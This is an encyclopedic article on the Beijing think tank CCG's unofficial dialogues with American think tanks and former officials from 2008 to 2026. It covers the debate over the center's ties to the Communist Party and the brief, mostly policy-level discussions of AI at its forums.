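# The Center for China and Globalization's unofficial dialogues with American think tanks and former officials

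## What CCG is and how its American visits began, 2008 to 2019

The Center for China and Globalization (CCG) is a think tank in Beijing that works on trade, migration and China's relations with the rest of the world. Wang Huiyao, who goes by Henry Wang in English, and Mabel Lu Miao founded it in 2008 and still run it, Wang as president and Miao as secretary general. It is legally a non-governmental organization. CCG sends delegations to the United States and hosts American scholars and former officials in Beijing. It calls this work Track II diplomacy, a term for talks between private citizens on matters that governments decide.

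The exchanges continued as relations between the two governments worsened through a trade war, a pandemic and American limits on selling advanced chips to China. In recent years they have also covered artificial intelligence. Their results are hard to judge because CCG itself wrote much of the public record, and American hosts seldom publish accounts of private meetings. Since 2018, politicians and researchers have also disputed how independent CCG is of the Chinese Communist Party.

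### Track I, Track 1.5 and Track II

Track I means official talks between governments. In Track II, scholars, business leaders or retired officials speak for themselves about questions their governments are handling. In Track 1.5, serving officials join the private experts, but attend unofficially or as hosts.

Unofficial talks are useful because nobody present can commit a government. Suppose a retired Chinese trade negotiator wants to know how Washington would react to a particular concession. If a serving official raised the idea, it would become an offer, which the Americans could leak or accept without giving anything in return. At a private meeting in New York, the retired negotiator can describe the idea, see how the Americans react and report home without Beijing having proposed anything. Such talks can also clear up misunderstandings, such as when one side mistakes a routine regulation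 for a deliberate provocation. In both cases, the talks can influence policy only if someone reports the results to people in office.

In the more formal version, two institutions regularly bring together high-level delegations. One such series held its third meeting in New York in February 2026, and the Chinese delegation included a former deputy governor of China's central bank, according to *达巍随团赴美国出席中美高级别二轨对话第三次会议* (2026), a notice from CISS, a security-studies center at Tsinghua University.

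CCG uses the term "Track II" more loosely. Wang and Miao (2022), writing in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, contrast it with diplomacy between governments and describe it as a special, unofficial kind that relies on flexibility and wide contacts and is conducted through, for example, think tanks or scholars. In a later article, *中美关系进入新“窗口期”?*, they briefly define it as unofficial diplomacy. By that definition, public panels and visits to congressional offices count. Their tally of meetings on their 2022 trip even includes US government departments, which stricter usage would place closer to Track 1.5. *China's First Think Tank Overseas Visit since Covid*, published on the Chinese web portal NetEase, calls the whole month-long tour of three continents Track II. A count of CCG's "Track II" activities therefore does not show how many closed dialogues it held.

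### Leaders and funding

Wang began as an official in China's foreign trade ministry and then went to Canada, where he earned an MBA and later a doctorate. He was the Quebec government's chief trade representative in Hong Kong and Greater China and held senior posts at two Canadian engineering companies. He was also a fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School and at the Brookings Institution in Washington, and he drew on that experience for much of what he wrote about American think tanks.

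In 2015 Premier Li Keqiang appointed Wang a counsellor to the State Council, China's cabinet. The post was advisory, unlike that of a state councillor, who is a member of the cabinet and ranks above most ministers. Wang has since left it. The Economist described him in 2022 as something of a go-between for technocratic ministries, Chinese entrepreneurs and foreign embassies.

CCG says it is funded by donations and grants from Chinese private companies and multinationals, and that it takes no money from the government. *Whispering advice, roaring praises*, a May 2024 study by MERICS, a German institute that specializes in China, repeats this account without contradicting it.

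CCG also points to outside recognition. The East is Read, a newsletter that CCG hosts, cites its special consultative status at the United Nations Economic and Social Council, a "4A" rating as a non-governmental organization, and a place among the top 50 "best independent think tanks" in a 2020 index from the University of Pennsylvania. The UN status and the rating confirm CCG's legal form. The index is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Pennsylvania program that compiled it also organized an annual think-tank forum in Beijing with CCG, as CCG's event pages from 2018 and 2019 show. The 2019 page, *第四届中国全球智库创新年会暨2019国际顶尖智库高级研修班*, also lists a training course whose hosts included an institute of China's foreign-languages publishing bureau, which produces material about China for readers abroad.

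### The visits up to 2019

CCG says it sent two or more delegations a year to the United States before the pandemic. Their hosts ranged from Brookings and the Council on Foreign Relations to the conservative Heritage Foundation and Hudson Institute. The public record of the visits is fullest for 2018 and 2019, and no itineraries turned up for the earliest years.

Trade was the main subject. In March 2018 Edward Alden, a trade specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, was due to lecture at CCG in Beijing on what was driving the Trump administration's trade policy. CCG's announcement (2018) mentioned a series of American trade investigations, China's new label as a "strategic competitor", and doubts in Washington about whether engagement was worthwhile. CCG's delegations were travelling to make the case for engagement.

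CCG reported more than twenty events during a 2019 visit, this time describing them as people-to-people diplomacy. That December, Wang took part in a debate on Chinese power at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, and Brookings released a podcast in which he and the economist David Dollar discussed whether China was undermining the global economic order or helping to build it.

American hosts' own listings confirm public appearances like these. The private meetings are known only from CCG's accounts. No American readout of a private meeting from this period has been found, and neither has any record of a session on artificial intelligence.

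### The Wilson Center panel of May 2018

The best-documented episode of these years concerns a panel that Wang did not join. The Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, a Washington research center that Congress created, invited him to speak on May 9, 2018, at an event on Chinese influence operations organized by its Kissinger Institute on China and the United States. *The Month in US-China Relations* (Pho, 2018), the institute's digest for that month, listed "China's Global Influence" in its tracker of major issues.

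Before the event, Senator Marco Rubio, then chair of the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, wrote to the center and asked it to disclose Wang's affiliation with the United Front Work Department, the party office that oversees efforts to win support from groups outside the party. Bethany Allen-Ebrahimian reported the letter in Foreign Policy on May 7. Wang never confirmed that he would attend, and the panel lost its Chinese speaker. On May 9 CCG issued a statement that gave one of the titles at issue, vice chairman of the Western Returned Scholars Association. The association is for Chinese who have studied abroad and comes under the United Front Work Department.

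Wang instead visited the Council on Foreign Relations, the Heritage Foundation and the Asia Society, according to CCG's Chinese-language report of the trip. The report's headline was about opening new prospects for think-tank "Track II diplomacy".

On May 11, Jonas Parello-Plesner, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, published an essay about Wang, *Raising the Red Flag* (2018), subtitled "The Curious Case of Mr. Wang and the United Front". In June, Parello-Plesner and Allen-Ebrahimian spoke together at a Hudson event. Hudson's announcement of the event, *Chinese Influence Operations in the Democratic World* (2018), estimated that the Chinese Communist Party spent $10 billion a year on influence in foreign democracies.

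In late September 2018, Wang spoke about trade at Hudson. The caption to a photograph of him there, in China Daily's *Across America (Sept 28)* (2018), presents the event as part of CCG's effort to exchange views with American think tanks. He visited the Wilson Center in 2019 and spoke on one of its online panels in 2020.

Wang lost one appearance over the affair, and his name became linked to the united front question, but few hosts turned him away afterward. Rubio had asked for disclosure, and a host could disclose Wang's affiliations and still want to hear him.

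### The dispute over independence

Mao Zedong called the united front a "magic weapon", one of three alongside party building and armed struggle, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China 201 United Front* (2026). Alex Joske, who studied the system for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), describes it in The Strategist's *The party speaks for you* (2020) as a network of party and state agencies that influence groups outside the party, especially those that claim to represent civil society. Much of this work is legal and open. In Sinopsis' interview *Decoding united front work from Australia to Europe*, Joske said that united front work concentrates on "representative individuals", and that seats on consultative bodies seem in practice to reward and cultivate leaders of non-party groups. This is why critics see significance in honorary posts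 that might otherwise look like résumé padding.

Besides his post in the returned scholars' association, Wang was a standing director of the China Overseas Friendship Association, an outward-facing name for a bureau of the United Front Work Department. Joske's full report for ASPI also places him on an advisory board of the department. He has sat on the central committee of the Jiusan Society, one of the eight minor parties that China permits under Communist leadership.

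CCG itself has ties to the party and the government. The party's International Department coordinates an alliance of think tanks, including CCG, that supports the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure program. According to its own profile, CCG is also a research base for a group under the party's Central Committee that coordinates talent policy, and a founding member of a think-tank alliance on US research that the Ministry of Finance set up. The profile also lists a former minister of commerce and two former vice ministers among CCG's leading figures.

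Hardly anyone disputes that most of these ties exist, and CCG lists several on its own pages. They show that the party-state knows and trusts Wang, but not that the United Front Work Department chooses CCG's guests or writes its talking points. No document showing such control has surfaced.

The most awkward item for CCG was a 2015 press release of its own, which named a committee of the returned scholars' association as one of CCG's initiators. CCG responded in "Facts about CCG", a statement of March 30, 2023, the month the American news company Semafor announced a partnership with it. The statement denied that the association had "founded, run, or financed" CCG, and said that Wang sat on an advisory council there but was not employed by the association. It said the 2015 claim was incorrect, and explained that private think tanks in China face strict legal requirements, so CCG's staff had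 claimed the most respectable link they plausibly could.

This explanation is believable, since a private body in China has strong reason to claim official backing. But it is an odd defense, because it relies on readers accepting CCG's present account of itself on the ground that an earlier one was false. It also doesn't address most of Wang's personal appointments.

MERICS takes a middle position. It classes CCG as private and "without official governmental affiliation", but also lists possible links to the United Front Work Department and the party's international department. It bases the possible United Front link mainly on the returned scholars' association, on whose council Wang sat until 2021. MERICS concedes that this does not directly confirm the link, but thinks CCG is probably more entwined with the party-state than it wants to admit, and advises treating its independence with caution.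 CCG responded by repeating that it is neither a government nor a party body.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. CCG defends its independence by pointing to who founded it, who funds it and who employs its staff. Americans tend to judge their own institutions by a similar test. A Hoover Institution chapter on Chinese influence describes the norm that a think tank should turn down money from a funder who tries to interfere with its research, a test CCG may well pass.

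In China, though, the state can control a think tank without paying for it. MERICS explains that, under rules introduced in 2017, a private think tank must register with the Ministry of Civil Affairs and have a government department or social-science federation as its supervisor. The supervisor reviews its personnel, seminars, party building and foreign exchanges, and a think tank that loses its supervisor can lose its registration. MERICS does not identify CCG's supervisor. One independent think tank, the well-regarded Unirule Institute of Economics, which pressed for market reform, had to close in 2019. Wu (2025), in *Think Tanks in China's Foreign Policymaking*, calls the freedom that remains "guided autonomy" and applies the term to foreign policy institutes whatever they call themselves. This seems the most accurate description of CCG too, and it would hold even if all of Wang's united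 front posts were ceremonial.

The nationalist attacks that CCG's defenders can cite are poor evidence of its distance from the state, because CCG was attacked for supporting government policies. In 2020 nationalists called Wang a traitor online because he and CCG had promoted easier permanent residency for foreigners, under rules drafted by the Ministry of Justice. They attacked again in October 2025, when CCG praised the government's new visa for young science and technology graduates.

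In 2021, scholars at a CCG meeting criticized China's propaganda abroad, partly for merely mirroring propaganda at home. Posts about the meeting then began to disappear from Chinese media. CCG had given a platform to views that censors did not want circulated.

MERICS offers three possible explanations when a Chinese scholar departs from the official line: the scholar may be showing real courage, the authorities may tolerate the dissent because it is useful, or they may have arranged it to make the speaker seem credible. An outsider usually cannot tell which explanation is right.

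Wang's former post and his circle of retired ministers were a large part of the reason for Americans to meet him. A Chinese scholar with no ties to any ministry may explain the country well but cannot pass messages to officials or report what worries them. Wang could plausibly do both. That access also posed a difficulty for American visitors, because people keep it by staying in favor with those who grant it. According to MERICS, CCG can explain government positions for Beijing and test foreign reactions to an idea without committing the government or risking its reputation. This is close to the textbook purpose of Track II, and it is also what a critic would expect of an influence operation.

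MERICS advises European officials to keep talking but to learn the current official talking points beforehand so they can recognize them. The advice also applies to Americans. At a seminar CCG held in October 2023, Chinese think-tank scholars complained that approval procedures for meeting foreigners and travelling abroad were tightening, and that the pressure to repeat official messages made it harder to persuade anyone once they were abroad.

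## Online dialogues and the return to travel, 2020 to 2024

The pandemic stopped CCG's delegations in early 2020, and its exchanges moved online. CCG held many of these conversations in public, gave excerpts to newspapers and later reprinted some of them in books. The talks are therefore much better documented than the earlier visits, but they were no longer private. A retired official who expects China Daily to quote him is unlikely to suggest a concession, so these events were closer to broadcast debates than to Track II in the stricter sense.

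### Thomas Friedman on trust and technology

On March 29, 2021, Wang spoke online with Thomas Friedman, the New York Times columnist. Senior Chinese and American officials had just traded accusations in front of cameras in Alaska. China Daily's *Managing the US-China relationship* (2021) printed excerpts from the conversation.

Friedman's main argument was that the two countries' different values began to matter when China started selling Americans a different kind of product. For forty years, he said, China sold Americans "shallow goods" such as shoes and solar panels, and America sold China "deep goods" such as computers and software. Americans could buy Chinese shoes without caring about China's political system, but once the telecoms company Huawei wanted to handle their phone calls, they had to decide whether they trusted it.

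Wang replied that China had lifted 800 million people out of poverty and that the world should be more tolerant of different systems. He said the gap between the two countries was partly cultural rather than ideological. He also suggested letting Huawei experiment in the United States to build the trust that Friedman thought it lacked.

Wang and Friedman agreed about decoupling, the separation of the American and Chinese economies. Wang thought it would be very hard, and Friedman said that a "tech Cold War" would hurt America as well as the world. Friedman wanted China to depend on Intel's chips and was content for America to depend on Chinese supply chains, because he expected politics to follow interdependence. Washington had by then restricted Huawei's access to American technology, so Chinese firms already had reason to see such dependence as a weakness. Neither man raised this in the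 published excerpts, which contain no other remarks on chips and no mention of export controls. The excerpts don't include any discussion of AI either, though Friedman listed "deep mind" and "deep fake" among new phrases that use the word "deep".

Friedman also complained that the two countries no longer held frank talks that ended with a to-do list. The published conversation produced no such list, but Wang proposed expanding the Beijing-based Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank into a world bank for infrastructure, with the United States and Japan as members.

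### The think-tank dialogue of July 2021

On July 30, 2021, CCG held a dialogue with three American speakers from what it counted as four institutions. John Thornton was chair emeritus of Brookings and co-chair of the Asia Society, Adam Posen was president of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, and J. Stapleton Roy, a former ambassador to China, had founded the Wilson Center's Kissinger Institute. Zhu Guangyao, a former vice minister of finance and an adviser to CCG, joined Wang on the Chinese side.

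Posen said the quarrel was not really about economics. He argued that shrinking heavy industries had too much political influence in both countries, and that under President Biden the dispute had moved from trade to technology. Officials in each country now saw the other as a threat to their own system, a fear Posen considered mostly exaggerated. Zhu agreed that the problem went beyond economics, but still saw trade as the anchor of the relationship. Trade had reached $580 billion in 2020 and was growing fast. He wanted Washington to remove its tariffs, and he blamed the "technology war" for some of the damage.

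They disagreed most clearly over the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade pact that grew out of one the United States had helped design and then abandoned. Wang said CCG had been the first Chinese think tank to propose that China join the original pact, and he wondered whether the United States might return to negotiations. Posen preferred that both countries stay out for the time being. He said each would probably demand changes to the rules or their enforcement as a condition of joining, while a strong pact that neither dominated would press both to raise their standards. China applied to join that September.

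Roy thought Washington was wrong to speak of dealing with China "from a position of strength". He also thought Beijing was making an enormous mistake by tying its military power to its international standing, because Americans could then see no limit to how large China's military might become. Zhu answered that China had suffered many foreign invasions and wanted to protect its sovereignty, territory and right to development, but he did not say how strong a military this required.

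Thornton dismissed talk of decoupling as mostly emotional. He recommended that each president appoint one trusted person and tell the two to stay in a room until they had solved the problem. He thought the climate envoys John Kerry and Xie Zhenhua were doing this.

No one mentioned AI, chips or export controls by name. Zhu made the most specific remark on technology when he said that the two governments had finished 90 percent of an investment treaty under President Obama, and that data privacy and the movement of data across borders were among the main issues left. The Americans were willing to contradict their hosts in public, both on a proposal CCG cared about and on China's military plans.

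### Graham Allison and the Thucydides trap

CCG's longest-running public conversation of these years was with Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist and former assistant secretary of defense. Allison popularized the term "Thucydides's Trap", named after the Greek historian of the war between Athens and Sparta. In *Graham Allison on "Destined for War"* (2017), a Carnegie Council interview about his book, he explained the trap as the danger created when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one. The book examined sixteen such rivalries from the past five centuries and found that twelve ended in war. Four ended peacefully, so Allison was warning of a tendency. The sixteen cases were chosen to illustrate a theory and are too few to estimate the odds of war between the United States and China.

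Allison had already given the keynote speech at a forum at CCG's headquarters in March 2019, which he published as *How to Escape the Thucydides Trap* (Allison, 2019). On April 6, 2021, he spoke online with Wang and Li Chen, a security scholar at Renmin University in Beijing. China Daily's *China, US not fated to fall in Thucydides' trap* reported that he compared China and the United States to the ends of a seesaw, with China growing stronger and wealthier. A second online dialogue followed in March 2022.

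The theme of the 2021 dialogue was "rivalry partnership", meaning that the two countries would compete and cooperate at the same time. China-US Focus lists the pandemic and climate change among the topics, but not AI, chips or export controls. Wang's position was close to Allison's, though he put more weight on peaceful coexistence. The idea is easy to accept when applied to pandemics and climate change, but it is less helpful for advanced chips, which a Chinese company may regard as ordinary trade and the Pentagon as a military advantage.

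Wang's *Escaping Thucydides's Trap* collects Allison's views and writings from 2017 to 2022. Judging by the publisher's description, the book seems closer to a collection of Allison's work than to the dialogue described in its subtitle. CCG launched the English and Chinese editions in Beijing on March 22, 2024, and Allison attended. According to Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese politics, he recalled President Xi Jinping's early interest in the trap and again called for a relationship that combined cooperation and competition.

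Five days later Xi met a group of American businesspeople and academics, and they agreed that the trap was avoidable. Wang (2024), in *There's a path beyond Thucydides trap*, noted how close together the two events were. The timing doesn't show that the launch influenced the meeting, and Xi had been interested in the idea long before. Zichen Wang (2024), in *Xi Jinping on the Thucydides Trap*, called Beijing's engagement with Allison "damage control". On that reading, Chinese leaders talk about the trap to rebut a popular theory that makes China's rise look dangerous. CCG's Wang and Allison presented the book together again at the Munich Security Conference in 2025.

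### The 2022 tour

CCG started travelling again while China's borders were still largely closed. Wang, Miao, CCG vice president Mike Liu and researcher Wang Wei toured Asia, North America and Europe from June 22 to July 21, 2022. They spent June 28 to July 8 in New York and Washington, where they held thirty meetings, by CCG's count.

The think tanks on the tour included the Council on Foreign Relations, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Carnegie, the Stimson Center, the Atlantic Council and the Peterson Institute. The delegation also met with the US Chamber of Commerce, the US-China Business Council and more than ten officials at the State Department. It talked with Friedman and with Qin Gang, China's ambassador to Washington. In New York, the delegation discussed globalization, investment in China and international communications with business leaders. In its account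 of the American visit, CCG cited economic disagreements and the war in Ukraine as the background but did not mention AI, chips or export controls, although Washington announced sweeping limits on chip sales to China three months later.

It is useful for dates and names, but it includes little of what anyone argued and isn't always accurate. For example, it lists Posen as president of CSIS, a year after CCG had hosted him as president of the Peterson Institute. No American readout of the meetings has turned up.

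CCG described its delegation as the first from a Chinese think tank to make "such an international tour" since the pandemic began. Even if that is true, a scholar travelling alone or a group visiting one country could have gone earlier. Beijing Review's *Navigating Sino-U.S. relations beyond diplomacy* describes a surge of Chinese think-tank activity in 2022 and 2023, including visits to Washington and New York. Where it gives dates for American trips by scholars from other Chinese institutes, they are in June and November 2023. These dates are consistent with CCG's claim, but no independent confirmation has turned up.

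Another Track II dialogue, which the China-U.S. Green Fund leads together with the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, reached consensus on principles for semiconductors, data and financial services in sessions in December 2022 and February 2023, according to Beijing Review. Its participants usually drafted a consensus document and shared it with government agencies on both sides. No comparable document from CCG's 2022 tour has been found.

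### The partnership with Semafor

The delegation had also met Justin Smith and Ben Smith, the founders of the news company Semafor, in New York or Washington before the company launched. About eight months later, in March 2023, Semafor announced a series of events called "China and Global Business", developed with CCG. *Semafor launches ‘China and Global Business’ platform* (Smith, 2023) described a meeting in New York in June and a forum in Beijing on October 17–19. The agenda covered trust, decoupling, new markets and climate change, but not AI, chips or export controls by name. Wang, Thornton and a former governor of China's central bank joined the advisory board.

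Axios' *Semafor's China problem* (2023) said that CCG and Wang had misled Western audiences about their ties to the Communist Party. It reported that Wang's Chinese-language biography, unlike his English one, had listed him as an adviser to the United Front Work Department, and that he removed the line after Foreign Policy reported the link in 2018. Axios also noted that Semafor had not explained how it would disclose CCG's affiliations to audiences. CCG called the suggestion that Americans needed a warning "inappropriate and insinuating".

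Semafor had already defended the partnership in a blog post, saying that Chinese law requires foreign news organizations to work with local partners on such events. Its other partner was the China Public Diplomacy Association, which is under the foreign ministry. Semafor said it would pay CCG for its services, take no money from the Chinese partners or government, and keep full editorial and commercial control. It also said it did not believe that local groups operated independently of the party.

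This was a reasonable defense of Semafor, but it was awkward for CCG, whose partner had just rejected its claim to independence. Semafor's editorial control was also limited in practice, because the Chinese partners were to secure official approvals and formally invite the Chinese speakers and audience members. That left Semafor with more freedom to choose questions than speakers. No record has turned up that the Beijing forum took place.

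### The October 2023 forum in Beijing

CCG held a forum of its own on October 23, 2023, with nearly 100 participants from more than 20 countries and regions. The co-organizer was the Chinese People's Association for Friendship with Foreign Countries, a national body for people-to-people diplomacy. Supporters included a research institute of China's foreign-languages publishing bureau, the China-United States Exchange Foundation and Germany's Konrad Adenauer Foundation. In an opening speech recorded in the Center for China and Globalization's 130-page *Transcript* (2023), Gao Anming, the publishing bureau's editor-in-chief, said he hoped CCG would do more to spread a Chinese voice of friendship and cooperation abroad.

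American speakers included Joseph Nye of Harvard, Michael Pillsbury of the Heritage Foundation, Doug Bandow of the Cato Institute, Colin Bradford of Brookings and Matt Ferchen of Yale. George Geh and Peter Walker came from the China Institute in America, a cultural organization in New York. Bradford wanted Europe and middle powers to join a conversation that Washington and Beijing were handling badly on their own. Walker said that American executives largely opposed US policy toward China but had asked him not to name them.

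Pillsbury was less diplomatic, and blamed the Chinese side for the fact that talks on trade, nuclear stability and military contacts had stopped or never begun. Ren Xiao of Fudan University replied that China's defense minister could hardly meet his American counterpart while under American sanctions, and called it a matter of dignity. Late in the day Richard Walker, an editor at the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, said that Western guests had criticized their own governments but he had heard no self-criticism from the Chinese. Zhang Wei, a Chinese professor of human rights law, then said that China had learned from foreign criticism and changed its laws, but he did not name any current mistake.

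Pillsbury also said that Wang had been a channel to Trump during the trade talks of President Trump's first term, and that economists at CCG and elsewhere had passed on specific ideas about what China would accept. Lü Xiang, a CCG fellow, added that his discussions with Pillsbury had reached decision-makers on both sides and played a crucial role in the first-phase trade agreement. An American's testimony that CCG's contacts helped is useful evidence, but both men were describing contacts in which they had taken part, at CCG's own event, and neither said which term of the agreement had changed as a result.

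This was the first of the exchanges described here in which speakers treated AI as a problem for the two governments. Nye called its military use a new problem that would require cooperation, and said that Xi and Biden should discuss it. Li Chen, who had joined Allison's 2021 dialogue, doubted that the lessons of nuclear arms control would apply easily to AI, because it has civilian as well as military uses. He also found the American position confusing, because Washington would struggle to get serious negotiations on military risk if it was trying to suppress China's AI research and infrastructure. Li proposed cooperating on beneficial uses while holding separate talks about the dangers.

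He raised a real difficulty, although an American official could reply that rivals have often negotiated over weapons while denying each other technology. No American addressed it in the sessions that followed. The two governments held their first official AI talks in Geneva the next May, but no public record connects those talks to this forum.

Others mentioned AI briefly. The British sociologist Martin Albrow named it as one of four threats to human existence. Bruno Liebhaberg, who runs a regulation think tank in Brussels, said that major players had blocked his proposal for a global digital board at the G20, and welcomed Britain's decision to invite China to its AI conference. The Australian scholar James Laurenceson recalled that his country's trade minister had called American export controls "draconian", and Jiang Shan, a former Chinese commerce official, said such controls were bad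 for contacts between the two countries. Nobody mentioned semiconductors by name. AI took up only a few minutes of a day with more than fifty speeches.

### American visitors in 2023 and 2024

Other Americans came to CCG around the same time. Wang told the October forum that the US ambassador had joined a CCG discussion the month before with China's climate envoy and the European Union's ambassador. Because serving officials took part, that event was closer to Track 1.5 than to Track II. Miao said that a bipartisan group of young congressional staff had visited CCG's office in October and asked many questions about the Belt and Road Initiative. She took their curiosity as a sign that Americans were more interested in Chinese proposals than English-language media suggested. No account of the visit by the staff members themselves has been found. Allison is the best-documented American visitor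 in 2024, and no fuller list of guests has been found.

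## Visits, forums and discussion of AI, 2025 and 2026

On February 15, 2025, CCG hosted a lunch at the Munich Security Conference. Donald Trump had returned to the White House the month before and had already put an extra 10 percent tariff on Chinese goods. The guests discussed AI only briefly but argued at some length about whether talking to China works. Pekingnology's *CCG's side event within Munich Security Conference 2025* contains the full transcript, which the speakers had not yet reviewed.

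### Froman and Allison in Munich

Michael Froman, a US Trade Representative under President Obama who now heads the Council on Foreign Relations, was the most skeptical guest. He said the two governments worked well together on the financial crisis in 2009 but were hardly in contact by 2023. In the years between, American officials kept urging China to rely less on exports and more on demand at home. Froman recalled warning Chen Deming, a former Chinese commerce minister, that the favorable international conditions behind China's growth would disappear unless the two sides settled their economic differences. Around 2015 the Americans realized that their arguments were "falling on deaf ears." Washington then adopted the policies it had lectured China against, including protectionism and limits on foreign investment.

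This argument is hard for CCG to answer, because many people in those talks held office and could have changed policy, while private scholars can only advise. But Froman judged dialogue by whether it changed China's economic model, which is a demanding test. By his own account, the talks had at least warned Beijing of what was coming. He also still wanted an "honest open dialogue" about new rules among the United States, China and other large trading countries. He thought it should begin with small groups of countries willing to meet high standards, with others free to join later.

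Yao Yang, an economist at Peking University, thought the expectations had been mistaken. He said that during the last round of globalization everyone, including people in China, had believed that all countries would converge on the American system. That hadn't happened, he said, and a new world system would have to accept it. If Yao is right, a dialogue with narrower aims might do better than the ones Froman remembered. Froman partly agreed, saying Americans had learned to be humble about their ability to influence China's economic strategy. His complaint about subsidized overproduction is a separate matter, because cheap exports can close a factory abroad whether or not anyone expected China to become more like America.

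Wang replied by suggesting that the two governments add a second and third phase to the first-phase trade agreement from Trump's first term, and that Chinese carmakers invest in the United States instead of Mexico.

Graham Allison, whose earlier conversations with Wang had centered on the Thucydides trap, was more hopeful. He offered to bet $100 or $1,000 that relations would turn out surprisingly well within a year. His main reason was Trump, who had praised Xi during the campaign when no other candidate for national office had said anything positive about China. Allison could imagine a new joint communiqué in which Washington made clear that it did not oppose any peaceful reunification of Taiwan with the mainland. Wang liked the idea. Li Cheng, a political scientist at the University of Hong Kong, wondered whether pushing for such a text would only mobilize China's opponents in America.

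Daniel Kurtz-Phelan, the editor of Foreign Affairs, said he might take the bet, but for about $10. He expected several competing China policies rather than one, because nearly all of Trump's appointees were hawks, but for different reasons. He also pointed out that a trade deal would leave the South China Sea and the Taiwan Strait as dangerous as before. Both men could cite events from the next year. American tariffs on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent in April, and by the end of the year the two governments had a truce.

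AI first came up in Wang's opening remarks, when he noted that at a summit in Paris that week, 61 countries had signed a declaration to create an inclusive and sustainable framework for governing AI. He did not mention that the United States had refused to sign.

Wang then invited Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University dean and AI governance expert, to speak about China's advances in technology. A former American trade negotiator and the editor of Foreign Affairs were also in the room. Xue said he had expected to discuss the country's next Five-Year Plan and would keep to that "instead of innovation". He listed six priorities under discussion for the plan. His only remark about AI was that one of these, innovation and the digital economy, included spreading AI through various parts of the economy.

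Yao said that four of the world's top ten institutions for AI publications were Chinese, and that people in China worried about automation replacing too many workers. Wang said that DeepSeek, a cheap Chinese AI model that anyone can download, could benefit African countries. Arancha González Laya, a former Spanish foreign minister, came closest to raising the question of shared rules. She asked how much China was prepared to put into building international cooperation, and named AI as one area that needed it. Xue later said, about global leadership in general, that China had a huge agenda at home and would not fill the gaps the United States was leaving. Nobody mentioned chips or export controls by name, or described a danger from AI that the two countries might want to manage together.

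### New York and Washington during the tariff conflict

CCG's leaders went to the United States that April, when tariffs were at their peak and no trade talks were under way. In the public part of the trip, Wang spoke on April 23 at an informal meeting of UN Security Council members, where he defended the UN Charter and warned against unilateral action, according to Xinhua's *Rising unilateralism, economic protectionism undermine global development, says Chinese think tank leader* (2025).

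The evidence for a visit to the Council on Foreign Relations in New York the day before is much weaker, because no notice or readout from the Council was found. *Gao Zhikai, CCG, and the WRSA Connection* is the only account found. Its pseudonymous author, the blogger cpajim, is hostile to CCG but relays CCG's own report of the meeting. According to this account, the guests included Susan Shirk, a former deputy assistant secretary of state, and two of the Council's senior fellows, Huang Yanzhong and Carl Minzner. CCG described "candid, in-depth exchanges" on the state and future of the relationship.

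The blogger suspects the visit could have helped an effort to weaken American readiness for a nuclear or biological attack, because one guest studied nuclear security and another global health. The blogger concedes that this does not prove wrongdoing. The guests' specialties don't show what they discussed, and CCG's description, as the blogger reports it, mentions neither subject.

On April 25 CCG held a roundtable in Washington with nearly 30 scholars and policy experts. They came from institutions including Brookings, the Council on Foreign Relations, the Asia Society and the RAND Corporation, a research organization that does much of its work for the US government. The co-host was the China-West Dialogue, which Alan Alexandroff of the Global Summitry Project chairs with Colin Bradford of Brookings, and which has since become the Changing World Dialogue, according to Alexandroff (2025).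 Bradford had already spoken at CCG's 2023 forum in Beijing.

Wang moderated a first session on "human insecurity", meaning inequality, fragile institutions and weakening international norms. Bradford moderated the second, which covered trade, technology, regional disputes and global governance. *CCG Holds High-Level Expert Dialogue on China-US Relations*, the Turkish research center ANKASAM's summary of a China Daily report, mentions proposals from the second session for crisis communication channels and for more cooperation on subjects such as climate change and public health, but does not attribute them to particular speakers. There is no sign that anyone made a proposal about AI or chips, and no consensus document has been found.

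In *Center for China and Globalization holds annual meeting in D.C*, a report for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, King called the Washington roundtable a bright spot at a rough time. That seems a fair description of the event itself. About two weeks later, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva and agreed to cut tariffs substantially, but both governments had strong economic reasons to do so, and nothing published connects the roundtable to their decision.

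### The 2025 forums in Beijing

CCG opened its 11th China and Globalization Forum on May 22, ten days after the tariff agreement. Roughly 300 people from almost 60 countries attended. The China-United States Exchange Foundation, or CUSEF (2025), reported that the opening speakers included Kang Kyung-wha, a former South Korean foreign minister who was then president of the Asia Society in New York.

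CCG held the session on US–China relations with the Asia Society, and Wang chaired it with Jing Qian of the society's Center for China Analysis. CPNN's *300 Participants from 60 Countries Attend Annual Forum of China and Globalization*, which reprints parts of CCG's own account, gives the session's theme as trade-war "narratives". Zhao (2025) reported the discussion for Beijing Review in *Meeting of minds in Beijing provides insights into future trends*. Huang Ping, a former Chinese consul general in New York, argued that talk of trade war and great-power competition distorts how people see a relationship that still involved more than $660 billion in annual trade. Fred Teng, head of the America China Public Affairs Institute, blamed the media for a "simplified tale of confrontation".

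Speakers from both countries can agree on blaming narratives, since nobody present then has to defend a policy. That explanation is less convincing for technology, because an American limit on chip sales is legally binding and stops a Chinese company from buying the chip even when neither side has misunderstood the other.

Denis Simon, a specialist on Chinese technology then at Duke University, argued more concretely that research and higher education had kept going despite the political strain, and that the trust built there had helped steady the relationship in its most difficult moments. Simon had seen some of this himself as a founding member of the experts' group for an official US–China innovation dialogue that ran from 2008 to 2017. That history supports his claim about the past, but it is a less certain guide to AI because the technology has military uses.

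The East is Read's *Register for the 10th China Global Think Tank Innovation Forum* listed AI alongside governance, trade and climate as topics for another CCG forum that year, a meeting of think tanks on November 19 and 20. No account of what participants said about AI there has been found, so the announcement shows only that CCG planned to discuss it.

### California and Munich, February 2026

On February 9, 2026, a CCG delegation visiting California gave a keynote address at a lunch hosted by the University of California, Irvine, and the university's Long U.S.-China Institute. UC Irvine's *Recent CCG visit to the U.S* (2026) confirms the date and hosts but gives no topics, and refers readers to CCG's newsletter for the full story.

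Five days later CCG returned to Munich for a session on global supply chain security. The guest list that Miao read out, printed in the Center for China and Globalization's *CCG's official side event at Munich Security Conference* (2026), included serving officials from the US Department of Energy and the Federal Communications Commission, Britain's deputy national security adviser and two senior colonels from a Chinese military academy. These guests made the event closer to Track 1.5 than to Track II.

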